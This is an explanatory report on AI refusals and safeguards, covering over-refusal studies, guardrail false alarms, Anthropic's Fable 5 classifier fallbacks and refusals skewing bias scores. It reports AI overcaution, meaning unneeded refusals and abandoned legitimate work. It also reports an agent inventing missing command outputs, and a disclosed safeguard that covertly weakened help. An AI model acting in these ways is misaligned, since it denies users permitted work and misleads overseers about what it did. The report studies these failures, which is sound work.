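In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested how earlier refusals affect the way models handle ordinary tasks. They built simulated tools for 16 settings, including email, banking and a file system, and wrote everyday requests for each, such as checking a balance or listing files. Before each everyday request, they added up to 20 harmful requests to the conversation, each followed by a short refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that request." Refusing the harmful requests was justified, so only refusals of the everyday requests count as unneeded. The table shows the percentage of everyday requests each model refused, by number of earlier refusals.

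| Model | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 19.8 | 20.8 |

A single earlier refusal made little difference to most models. In the two Llama models, more than half of the increase in the refusal rate came within the first five earlier refusals. Even after 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 85% of the everyday requests. Gemma 4 4B had the highest refusal rate throughout, but it refused 15.7% of the requests with no history, and 20 earlier refusals added only about five percentage points.

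The refusals also made the models worse at using tools. Sun and colleagues ran two existing tests, BFCL Multi-Turn, where each task takes several actions in sequence, and API-Bank, which checks individual tool calls. After 20 refusals, average accuracy fell by 4.3 points on BFCL and 2.4 points on API-Bank. Accuracy rose slightly on both tests when the history instead held 20 ordinary tasks that the model had carried out, so the length of the conversation did not cause the drop.

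Qwen3.5-9B lost 13 points on BFCL, although it refused only 6.8% of the everyday requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. But a model can fail a task without refusing it, for example by replying in plain text when it should have called a tool. A developer who counted only refusals would miss such failures.

### Why some models are affected more

Model size explains some of the differences. The larger model was less affected in both the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 pairs. But Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the seven, was affected almost as much as Llama-3.1-8B, so training probably matters too.

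The models may also learn different things from the same history. One might learn to refuse harmful requests and another to refuse any request, and only the second lesson causes trouble with everyday tasks. Another experiment gives this idea some support. Sun and colleagues put 20 ordinary requests in the history and replaced the model's work on them with a short agreeable sentence, such as "Sure, I can help." Qwen3-30B's accuracy on API-Bank then fell from 88.0% to 65.5%. The model evidently copies patterns from its history, so it may have refused very few everyday requests because it could tell them apart from the harmful ones. No experiment tested this explanation directly.

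Across all seven models, the agreeable sentences lowered accuracy on API-Bank by about 13 points, far more than the refusals did. Part of the damage to tool use may therefore come from examples that answer requests with text alone, whether or not the text is a refusal.

A similar effect occurs with ordinary errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the conversation. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), that effect doesn't depend on model size and disappears in thinking mode, where a model reasons before it answers. Refusals may behave differently, but they are worth testing with thinking mode on and off.

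The experiment also differs from a real agent run. The researchers wrote the refusals themselves and put them one after another, whereas an agent would produce its own, with completed tasks in between. The completed tasks might weaken the effect, but a wrongly refused everyday request might strengthen it, because it would be a more misleading example than any in the test. Each trial ended after one everyday request, so the results don't show whether refusals keep building up.

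One possible remedy is to give the model only the most recent part of the conversation. This reduced repeated errors in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but the task there didn't require older context, whereas an agent may need page 212 of the inspection report at the end. Deleting only the refusals would keep more of the useful material, but the agent might not know that a section is missing. Woo and colleagues found a similar risk with deleted tool calls. Starting a new conversation with the finished summaries and a status field for each refused section would probably avoid both problems.

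### False alarms at different stages

Refusals from several checks on the same task can add up even if the model never sees an earlier refusal. Yang (2026) points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that any layer that fires raises the alarm. A harmless task therefore gets through only if every check passes it, and the same arithmetic applies to refusals over many calls. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), single safeguards left between 8% and 39% of 100 harmless prompts unanswered, so a stack of all of them, in which any one could stop a prompt, would leave at least 39% unanswered.

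Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, measured false alarms at different stages of an agent's work. Their agents controlled a simulated household robot and received 300 harmless tasks. A guardrail here is a separate check that can stop the robot, much as a safety classifier can block a request to a commercial model. It can act at one of three stages:

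- At the perception stage, it checks the instruction, and sometimes the camera image, before the agent makes a plan.
- At the planning stage, it checks the finished plan before the robot moves.
- At the control stage, it checks each action just before the robot carries it out.

The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks that each guardrail stopped when DeepSeek-V3.2 did the planning. All of these versions check text only.

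| Guardrail | Perception | Planning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 2.7 | 18.4 | – |
| EMBGuard | 18.1 | 26.8 | – |
| MADRA | 5.7 | – | – |
| RoboGuard | – | 3.3 | – |
| AgentSpec | – | – | 3.7 |
| RoboSafe | – | – | 74.9 |

Both guardrails that ran at two stages raised more false alarms at the planning stage than at the other. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because detailed plans contain action verbs that look risky out of context. For instance, an instruction to make a salad sounds harmless, but the plan for it may include picking up a knife and slicing.

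False alarms don't simply rise from stage to stage, however. RoboGuard stopped few tasks at the planning stage. Of the two control-stage guardrails, AgentSpec stopped 3.7% of tasks, the second-lowest rate among guardrails that ran at a single stage, while RoboSafe had the highest rate of all. A control-stage check runs before every action, so it has many chances to be wrong. If a task took ten actions and the checks were independent, a false-alarm rate of 13% per action would be enough to stop 75% of tasks. AgentSpec's rate was low even though it also checks every action. It matches actions against fixed rules, while RoboSafe relies on safety conditions written by a language model, which Wang and colleagues found overly sensitive in harmless situations.

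Each guardrail ran alone, so the study doesn't show what a stack of them would do, but the individual rates put bounds on it. If a developer used Llama Guard at the first two stages and AgentSpec at the third, the stack would stop 18.4% of harmless tasks if the false alarms overlapped completely and 24.8% if they never overlapped. Most of the false alarms in this example come from the planning check, so the developer would gain more by improving or replacing it than by removing either of the others.

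*StepGuard* (2026) gives some idea of what triggers these mistakes. Of 307 false alarms from a guardrail that checks individual steps, 43.6% involved harmless uses of sensitive tools. In another 25.7%, the agent had met something suspicious but handled it safely. Like refusals, such alarms would therefore cluster, in this case among people who work with sensitive tools.

Adding checks doesn't always lead to more refusals. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) counted a task as a false alarm if the agent refused unnecessarily even once. One safeguard caused false alarms in three of ten database tasks and two of ten terminal tasks, but two others caused none across all 50 harmless tasks. With only 50 tasks, the true false-alarm rate for either of those two could still be almost 6%.

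### How closely task completion follows false alarms

Wang and colleagues also measured how many harmless tasks the robot completed. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, it completed 64.8%. If a guardrail stopped tasks at random, and every stopped task failed, the completion rate would be

64.8% × (1 − *f*)

where *f* is the false-alarm rate. The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation.

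| Guardrail | False alarms | Tasks completed | Expected from formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama Guard, planning, text and image | 11.7% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| EMBGuard, planning, text and image | 19.4% | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama Guard, planning, text | 21.7% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, planning, text | 31.1% | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

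For the first five guardrails, the formula is accurate to within about two percentage points, so the tasks they stopped would have succeeded about as often as the others. RoboSafe did better than the formula predicts because it can suggest a corrected action instead of ending the task. It raised false alarms on all but 27 of the 300 tasks, but the robot completed 34, so at least seven succeeded after a false alarm.

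The accuracy lost per false alarm can vary with the kind of check. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tested guardrails on debates in which several models worked on a coding problem. A language-model judge flagged 51% of the harmless debates and lowered accuracy by 24.4 points, or about one correct answer lost for every two debates flagged. A self-check flagged 22% and lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, or closer to one correct answer lost for every four debates flagged.

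### More refusals but more successful tasks

All the tasks in these comparisons were harmless, so a guardrail could only worsen the result or leave it unchanged. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2027) tested a guardrail on tasks that also called for caution. AgentGuard gives a coding agent written guidance, loaded according to the type of work, but can't block its actions. Dai and Wang derived the guidance from 461 records of earlier failures. Under one guideline, the agent should record the failure if a command isn't supported, and not invent a result.

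The test had 100 tasks in copies of the same software project. Each task combined several steps of legitimate work with one problem step, which could be an unsafe request, a missing file or command, or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with the guidance and three times without it. Three reviewers judged all 600 runs.

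| Outcome | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0 of 300 | 58 of 300 |
| Completed all the harmless work | 147 (49.0%) | 126 (42.0%) |
| Handled the problem step correctly | 75 (25.0%) | 188 (62.7%) |
| Took at least one improper action | 207 (69.0%) | 80 (26.7%) |
| Fully successful | 65 (21.7%) | 105 (35.0%) |

A run was fully successful only if the agent completed all the harmless work that remained possible, handled the problem step correctly and took no improper action. Without the guidance, the agent finished the harmless work in 147 runs, but only 65 runs met all three conditions. In the other 82, it did what the user legitimately wanted and also did something wrong, such as inventing the output of a missing command. With the guidance, 105 of the 126 runs that finished the harmless work were fully successful. The share of these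 runs without any other fault thus rose from 44% to 83%, which more than made up for there being fewer of them. (This assumes that every fully successful run also counts as having completed the harmless work, as the definitions suggest.)

Although there were 58 unneeded refusals, the number of runs that completed their harmless work fell by only 21. Many of the refusals must therefore have occurred in runs that would have left something unfinished anyway, unless the guidance helped other runs finish more. The fall of 7 percentage points was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so a serious loss remains possible. Full success rose by 13.3 points, with an interval from 5.3 to 21.7.

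The reviewers also compared individual runs to see what the guidance had changed. It prevented an improper action in 129 runs, 100 of them without any loss of harmless work. In 25 runs, its only effect was to stop the agent from finishing legitimate work, and in seven it introduced a new fault. Blanket refusal therefore can't explain most of the improvement. The 29 runs with both a benefit and a loss suggest having the agent skip the problem step and carry on with the rest.

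The reviewers could tell from the records which runs had used the guidance, and this may have influenced their judgments. The test also covered only one model and one software project. A more capable model might handle more of the problem steps correctly without the guidance and so gain less from it.

### Judging a policy by its refusal rate

Dai and Wang report that unneeded refusals rose from none to 58 with AgentGuard. If they had reported only that count, AgentGuard would have looked clearly worse, because the count leaves out the improper actions the guidance prevented. It also doesn't distinguish a refusal that spoils a good run from one in a run that was already failing.

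Over-refusal rates alone don't show which models complete the most harmless tasks. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in simulated agent tasks averaging 14.7 turns. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar over-refusal rates, 16% and 17%, but GPT-4o completed 84% of the harmless tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72%. Gemma 3 12B had a higher over-refusal rate, 23%, but completed 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate, 7%, and completed 94%, while Llama-3.3-70B had a rate of 10% and completed 97%.

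Refusal rates also depend on the tasks. Llama-3.3-70B refused only 0.6% of Sun's everyday requests when the history contained no refusals. Asif and colleagues counted unjustified restrictions as well as outright refusals, which accounts for some of the gap. But their tasks also involved permissions and company policies, which can make a legitimate request look doubtful. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's rate on one benchmark applies to another kind of work.

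The share of tasks with a problem step matters for AgentGuard too, because every task in its test had one. In tasks without one, the guidance has much less to prevent but could still cause refusals. Suppose it lowered full success on those tasks by 7 points, the same as the fall in completed harmless work. It would then raise overall success only if more than about a third of all tasks contained a problem step. Dai and Wang did not measure the loss on tasks without a problem step, and it could well be smaller than 7 points because much of the guidance applies only when something goes wrong.

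Even below that share, the insurer might prefer the more cautious agent. An invented inspection result could lead the insurer to renew cover for an unsafe plant, whereas an employee can finish a skipped step, as long as the agent reports it.

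## Claude Fable 5 and the switch to another model during a task

A false alarm from most of the household robot's guardrails ended the task. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a false alarm often doesn't, because a less capable model can answer a request that a safety classifier flags. This switch, called a fallback, saves many tasks that a refusal would have stopped. But two models may then each do part of the same run, and a developer who doesn't check for the switch can easily miss it.

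### The launch in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations and gave everyone else Fable 5, which has extra classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered the flagged requests instead, and users of Anthropic's apps saw a notice when this happened.

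Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said it made them so broad because the model could help attackers exploit software flaws or do dangerous biological research, the same question might come from a researcher or an attacker, and attackers were expected to try hard to get past the safeguards. Anthropic added in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it blocked almost all biology questions at first, including many that were very likely harmless.

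This reasoning weighs a possible catastrophe against the inconvenience of a weaker answer. That inconvenience is usually small in a chat, because Opus 4.8 is a capable model, but it can be much larger in a long task, where the switch may affect all the work that follows.

The 5% figure is also an average across all kinds of sessions. On Terminal-Bench, a test of technical tasks on a computer's command line, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, according to system card figures cited by Digital Applied (2026). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

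### Hidden limits on AI development

Most of the early complaints concerned another safeguard. When someone asked for help developing the most advanced language models, Fable 5 would still respond, but Anthropic would deliberately make its help less effective without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's *System Card* (2026), a document on its tests and safety measures, and explained that it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards.

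Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to the original wording quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If each of those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened help (0.03 divided by 0.1). The true share was probably lower, since companies that develop AI are likely to send more traffic than most.

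Goldman reported several objections. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that such "secret sabotage" supported the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, argued that the limits would hold back medical research that depends on AI.

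Anthropic announced on June 10 that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. This addressed the complaints about secrecy but not those about the restriction itself. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

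In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

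For pipelines, a visible switch is probably better than hidden weakening, even if it brings more false alarms. A program can check which model wrote a response and send the case to a person if necessary. But it can't tell from the text whether a poor answer is an ordinary mistake or deliberately weakened help, so developers working on related subjects would have had reason to doubt every poor answer.

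### From the July return to Fable 5.2

On June 12, Anthropic suspended access to both models after the US government issued an export control directive. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had restored access to Fable 5 by July 1. Fable 5 returned with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

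On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that made the biology safeguards less strict and reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and those with both harmful and legitimate uses. After the update, Fable 5 could answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology.

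The reduction did not help all users equally. A student might have noticed a big improvement but a toxicologist hardly any, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. When the next version, Fable 5.1, came out on September 1, the biology software company LatchBio tested it and found that it answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one of the company's benchmarks.

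Fable 5.2, released in November, has the same basic arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests now have one of three outcomes:

| Flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Biology, chemistry or life sciences | Opus 5 answers |
| Development of advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
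| Attempt to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers |

These are the defaults in Anthropic's apps. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 can refuse too. Opus 5.5 now has classifiers similar to those on the Fable models and falls back to the same two models, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. Organizations that do legitimate life sciences research can apply for access with fewer restrictions, and there is a similar program for cybersecurity.

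Anthropic's billing rules suggest that false alarms are still more common in cybersecurity. If a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it in the biology, AI development and reasoning categories, where it says its false alarm rates are lowest, but not in cybersecurity.

### How a refusal reaches a program

Suppose the insurer runs its 50 calls on Fable 5.2 through the API, and call 31 sends the pages on gas storage. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memory and material from connected services. The instruction to summarize is harmless, but the pages could still trigger a refusal. Even if call 31 succeeds, its summary could trigger a refusal at call 49, which reads all 48 summaries. A component test that varied only the instruction would miss both refusals.

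LatchBio's results suggest that this happens often in scientific work. Across 10,552 runs, refusals on the biosecurity tasks mostly came almost immediately, but on the other benchmarks most came after Fable 5.1 had begun its analysis. In a typical run with one of these later refusals, the model had already executed four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of such runs, it had opened a data file in a particular format, which LatchBio took as a sign that the raw data had contributed to the refusal.

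The refusal rate also depended on the software running the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code and 49.3% in another agent program called Pi. With Opus 5, Claude Code had usually produced more refusals than Pi. A developer therefore can't predict a pipeline's refusal rate from the model and the subject alone.

When a classifier stops a request and the developer hasn't set up a fallback, the API still returns the success code 200, as Singh's broken tools did. Unlike those tools, it explicitly signals the refusal through the *stop reason*, a field in every successful response that records why the model stopped writing. Its value is "end_turn" when the model has finished and "refusal" when a classifier has intervened. If the refusal comes before any output, the response contains no text.

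Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to check the stop reason, because the fields that name the category and explain the refusal can be blank. A monitoring system that checks only for error codes misses these refusals. Batches, in which a developer submits many requests at once, have the same problem, because the API lists a refused request as "succeeded".

The insurer's program would need to check for more than one kind of refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three:

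| Source of the refusal | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| Safety classifier | Success code, with "refusal" as the stop reason |
| Check on the input or on copyright | Error code 400 |
| The model itself | Ordinary text |

In the original example, call 31 returned a sentence saying that it could not help. That response belongs in the last row, and a check of the stop reason would not catch it. But Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's launch guide for developers, that the model's own refusals also carried the "refusal" stop reason. Because the two descriptions conflict, it's safest to check both the stop reason and the text.

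A classifier can also intervene partway through an answer. If call 31 produced two sentences about the storage tanks before the refusal, a program that ignored the stop reason would treat them as the whole summary. Anthropic therefore tells developers to discard the partial text if no other model completes it.

Some pipelines may accidentally trigger the safeguard on reasoning. Developers sometimes have each call record its full reasoning in a separate field so that later calls or reviewers can check it. Anthropic lists such fields as a common cause of refusals under this safeguard, and it recommends no fallback model for those refusals. It still allows requests for a short explanation or the evidence behind an answer, which is enough for the insurer's note that a number in a blurred table might be 8.2 instead of 6.2.

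### Why refusals continue

The classifiers also read earlier messages, so a passage that has caused one refusal can cause another, even if the new request is about something else. Anthropic tells developers to remove the refused turn or clear the history, because refusals will otherwise continue. Bricken and colleagues also warn that sending the same request to the same model again produces another refusal.

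In the experiments on everyday tool requests, models seemed to imitate the refusals in their history. Here the cause is the refused material itself, so a single passage may block every later request that includes it.

A refusal does less damage with the insurer's separate calls than with an agent that reads the report in a single conversation. After a refusal at part 31, that agent might be unable to summarize the section on fire exits until the program removes the gas pages. The program must then also record that part 31 has no summary.

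### When another model takes over

A fallback lets a run continue without this reset. In Anthropic's apps, it happens automatically unless the user has turned it off. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. Developers using the API have to request a fallback. They can accept the model Anthropic recommends for each category or choose up to three themselves, which the API tries in order. The response includes the name of the model that wrote it and a marker showing where one model took over from another.

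After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the second model for about an hour. This avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail, but it can give the second model a large share of the work. If the insurer's agent makes 50 requests in one conversation and the classifier flags only request 31, the weaker model, Opus 5, could answer the last 20 requests (40% of the total), including the merge and the recommendation.

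These later responses contain no marker, because Fable never received the requests and so could not refuse them. A program that counted markers would find only one fallback in this run. To count all 20 responses from Opus 5, it would have to check either the model name in each response or the detailed usage record, which lists every attempt.

The second model also receives less information than the first one had. If a classifier interrupts a streamed response, the second model continues from the text so far, but it doesn't get the first model's reasoning or unfinished tool calls. If the response wasn't being streamed, the second model starts again without the partial text. The Opus models also can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning from earlier turns, so the API removes it. As with the clean search queries in Shi's experiments, any doubts that Fable 5.1 had but didn't write into its answers would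 be lost.

In a system with several agents, only the agent whose request is refused switches models. Bricken and colleagues note that the others stay on Fable 5, so the final result can combine work from both models even if the agents never exchange a full conversation. Developers must set up the fallback for each agent separately, and an agent without one receives the refusal.

If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal. A pipeline that worked in a small test could therefore be missing some outputs when many users run it at once. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and successful fallbacks separately and raising an alert when the two numbers diverge.

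### How evaluators scored the model

Organizations that test AI models had to decide how to handle the refused tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, typically scores a refusal as zero, so it looks the same as a failed attempt. The institute's *Fallbacks* describes an option that records an error instead, and another that retries the request on a second model and records which model answered.

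According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, evaluators of Fable 5 handled fallback answers differently. Artificial Analysis accepted them from Opus 4.8 for about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Vals AI published one set of scores that included fallback answers and another that counted refusals as failures. The ARC Prize Foundation withheld its private test because of an unrelated rule that Anthropic must keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days.

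The choice made a large difference on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table also includes the later Fable 5.1's results from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Model and benchmark | Score with fallback | Fallbacks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
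| Fable 5.1, Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second among the tested models by the first method and 94th by the second. The questions were the same, so the drop of 37.6 percentage points comes entirely from the scoring. Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered that share of the questions, so Fable 5 refused at least that many. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it did answer (55.56 divided by 62.38).

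The higher score shows what a developer can expect with a fallback and the lower one what to expect without it, so the right one to use depends on how the pipeline is set up. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows.

An overall score can hide the effect of fallbacks. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the Vals Index, which combines several benchmarks, when Vals AI included the fallback answers. Counting the refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 points, but fallbacks would matter a great deal to someone building a tool for science questions.

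### What the diverted tasks can show

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of long, economically valuable tasks with verifiable results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards affected about 35% of the tasks. Claude Code then switched to Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the change in a separate log, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done which part of the work.

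The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8. Some or all of this 5.2-point difference could come from differences between the tasks in the two groups rather than from the switch. The classifiers selected tasks that seemed to involve biology or cybersecurity, and these might have been harder for any model.

GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks in the untouched comparison and 24.0% in the comparison that included the diverted ones. If these figures cover the same two sets of tasks as Fable 5's, GPT-5.5 must have passed about 24% to 25% of the diverted tasks, so they were no harder for it than the others. That makes difficulty a less likely explanation for Fable 5's lower pass rate, although tasks that suit GPT-5.5 might not suit Claude.

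The published figures also don't fit together exactly. If 35% of the tasks were diverted, the two pass rates would give an overall rate of 21.0%, but the reported rate is 22.0%. A rate of 22.0% would fit a diverted share of about 15%, so the evaluators may have counted the affected tasks differently in the two calculations. The estimate for GPT-5.5 allows for either share.

Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% when it worked alone in the untouched comparison, close to the 17.6% for diverted tasks. The lower rate on diverted tasks may simply reflect a weaker model doing much of the work. The interruption could also have lowered the rate, because Opus 4.8 had to continue a plan it had not made. To separate the two effects, evaluators would have to rerun the diverted tasks with Opus 4.8 from the start. They would also need results for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the classifiers, but it was not publicly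 available.

The scores from Vals AI allow the same comparison for Fable 5.1. The numbers of passed tasks in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Passed without fallback | Passed with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 211 of 244 (86.5%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) |
| SRE Bench | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | 32 of 195 (16.4%) |

The gap on SRE Bench is large, but the comparison has the same weakness. The classifiers flagged three-quarters of the tasks, and the 67 they didn't flag might have been simpler. The fallback still helped, since without it the pipeline would have failed all 195 flagged tasks instead of passing 32 of them.

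Mercor, a company that produces benchmarks for professional work, largely avoided this problem by running the same tasks on Fable 5 before the suspension and after the July return, when the model had the new cybersecurity classifier. The model's pass rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on tasks that involved debugging software from the records the software produces while running, but only from 61.33% to 59.33% on tasks that involved connecting pieces of software. On a separate benchmark of office work, Fable 5 completed 246 of 480 tasks before the suspension and 243 after the return.

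Different tasks can't explain the fall in debugging scores. The stricter classifier is the most likely cause, since Anthropic had said the classifier would flag more harmless debugging requests, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of refusals, weaker answers and interrupted work. Even after the fall, Fable 5 ranked first on Mercor's software benchmark, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. A company choosing a model to write new software might reasonably ignore the change, but one that wants an agent to diagnose failing servers would need to know about the 19-point loss.

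## Refusals counted as data

In January 2024, Amazon was selling a dresser whose name began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request". Business Insider's *Amazon has been listing products with the title, 'I'm sorry'* (2024) describes a piece of hose named with a similar refusal, which said the task required trademarked brand names. Sellers had apparently used ChatGPT to write their listings and published its refusals without reading them. Amazon removed the listings and said it was improving its systems.

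Tangermann, in *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*, described a set of outdoor chairs whose listing still had unfilled placeholders for the product and its uses. AI Incident Database's *Incident 625* quotes a Washington Post report on another product, whose name included the model's statement that it could not complete the task "without the initial input". A search for the phrase "OpenAI use policy" would have caught the dresser but not this product.

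Any shopper could see that something was wrong with these listings. But when a program scores responses, it turns refusals into numbers too, and someone who reads only the average score can't see them.

### Refusals in a test for bias

A common way to test a model for bias is to ask it the same questions about different groups, score each answer for biased language, and compare the groups' averages. Researchers often remove refusals before scoring, because a one-line apology contains little to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines what this step removes and what happens without it.

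The prompts described an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition, either with symptoms or in remission. One set of 60 prompts asked how the model would feel about things such as renting the person a room or working with them. Another asked what action to take in matters such as housing assistance and caregiving. Each prompt had two versions, and three small open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral) responded to both, giving 360 responses per set.

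Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. Llama refused 154 times, about twice as often when the person was North Korean as when the person was American. When asked about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When asked about actions, it refused 58 prompts about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

The refusals may not reflect prejudice, since a request to help a North Korean could also raise concerns about international sanctions. Only one model refused, and the prompts were designed to probe for bias, so these rates don't show how common the problem is. But the large gap between the rates is useful for testing whether the usual scoring instruments would detect it.

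### How seven instruments scored the refusals

Kashif and colleagues tested two word lists, a classifier and four language-model judges. Bias-Lexicon lists 2,122 terms associated with bias, and HurtLex lists hateful words in 17 categories. The classifier, toxic-bert, was trained on examples of toxic comments. The judges were Llama 3.1, Mistral and two sizes of Gemma 3, and each labeled one response at a time as biased or not.

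The table shows how many refusals four of the instruments flagged and their ratios of North Korean to American bias scores. A ratio above 1 means the instrument measured more bias in responses about North Koreans.

| Instrument | Refusals flagged (of 154) | Feelings, refusals removed | Feelings, refusals included | Actions, refusals removed | Actions, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
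| Bias-Lexicon | 4 | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 154 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 17 | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 1 | 4.96 | 3.78 | – | – |

The Mistral judge has no ratio for actions because it flagged nothing there. Of the other three instruments, toxic-bert flagged no refusals, and the two Gemma judges flagged 117 and 152. The Gemma judges also flagged most ordinary answers, so their ratios stayed close to 1 either way.

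Four of the seven instruments therefore rated most or all refusals as clean. Suppose an instrument gives every refusal a score of 0. If *a* is the share of prompts answered for a group and *b* is the average score of those answers, the group's overall average is *a* × *b*. The ratio between two groups is then

(*a*₁ / *a*₂) × (*b*₁ / *b*₂)

On the questions about feelings, the three models answered 137 of 180 prompts about North Koreans and 160 of 180 about Americans, so *a*₁ / *a*₂ is 0.856. Multiplying the Llama judge's ratio of 2.38 by 0.856 gives 2.04, almost exactly the 2.03 in the table. The extra refusals make the models look less biased against North Koreans. A model that refused every question about North Koreans would score 0, the best possible score.

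The questions about actions produced the most misleading result. With refusals removed, Bias-Lexicon found almost no difference between the nationalities. With refusals included, it found less bias against North Koreans, even though Llama had refused 97% of the prompts about them and 55% of those about Americans.

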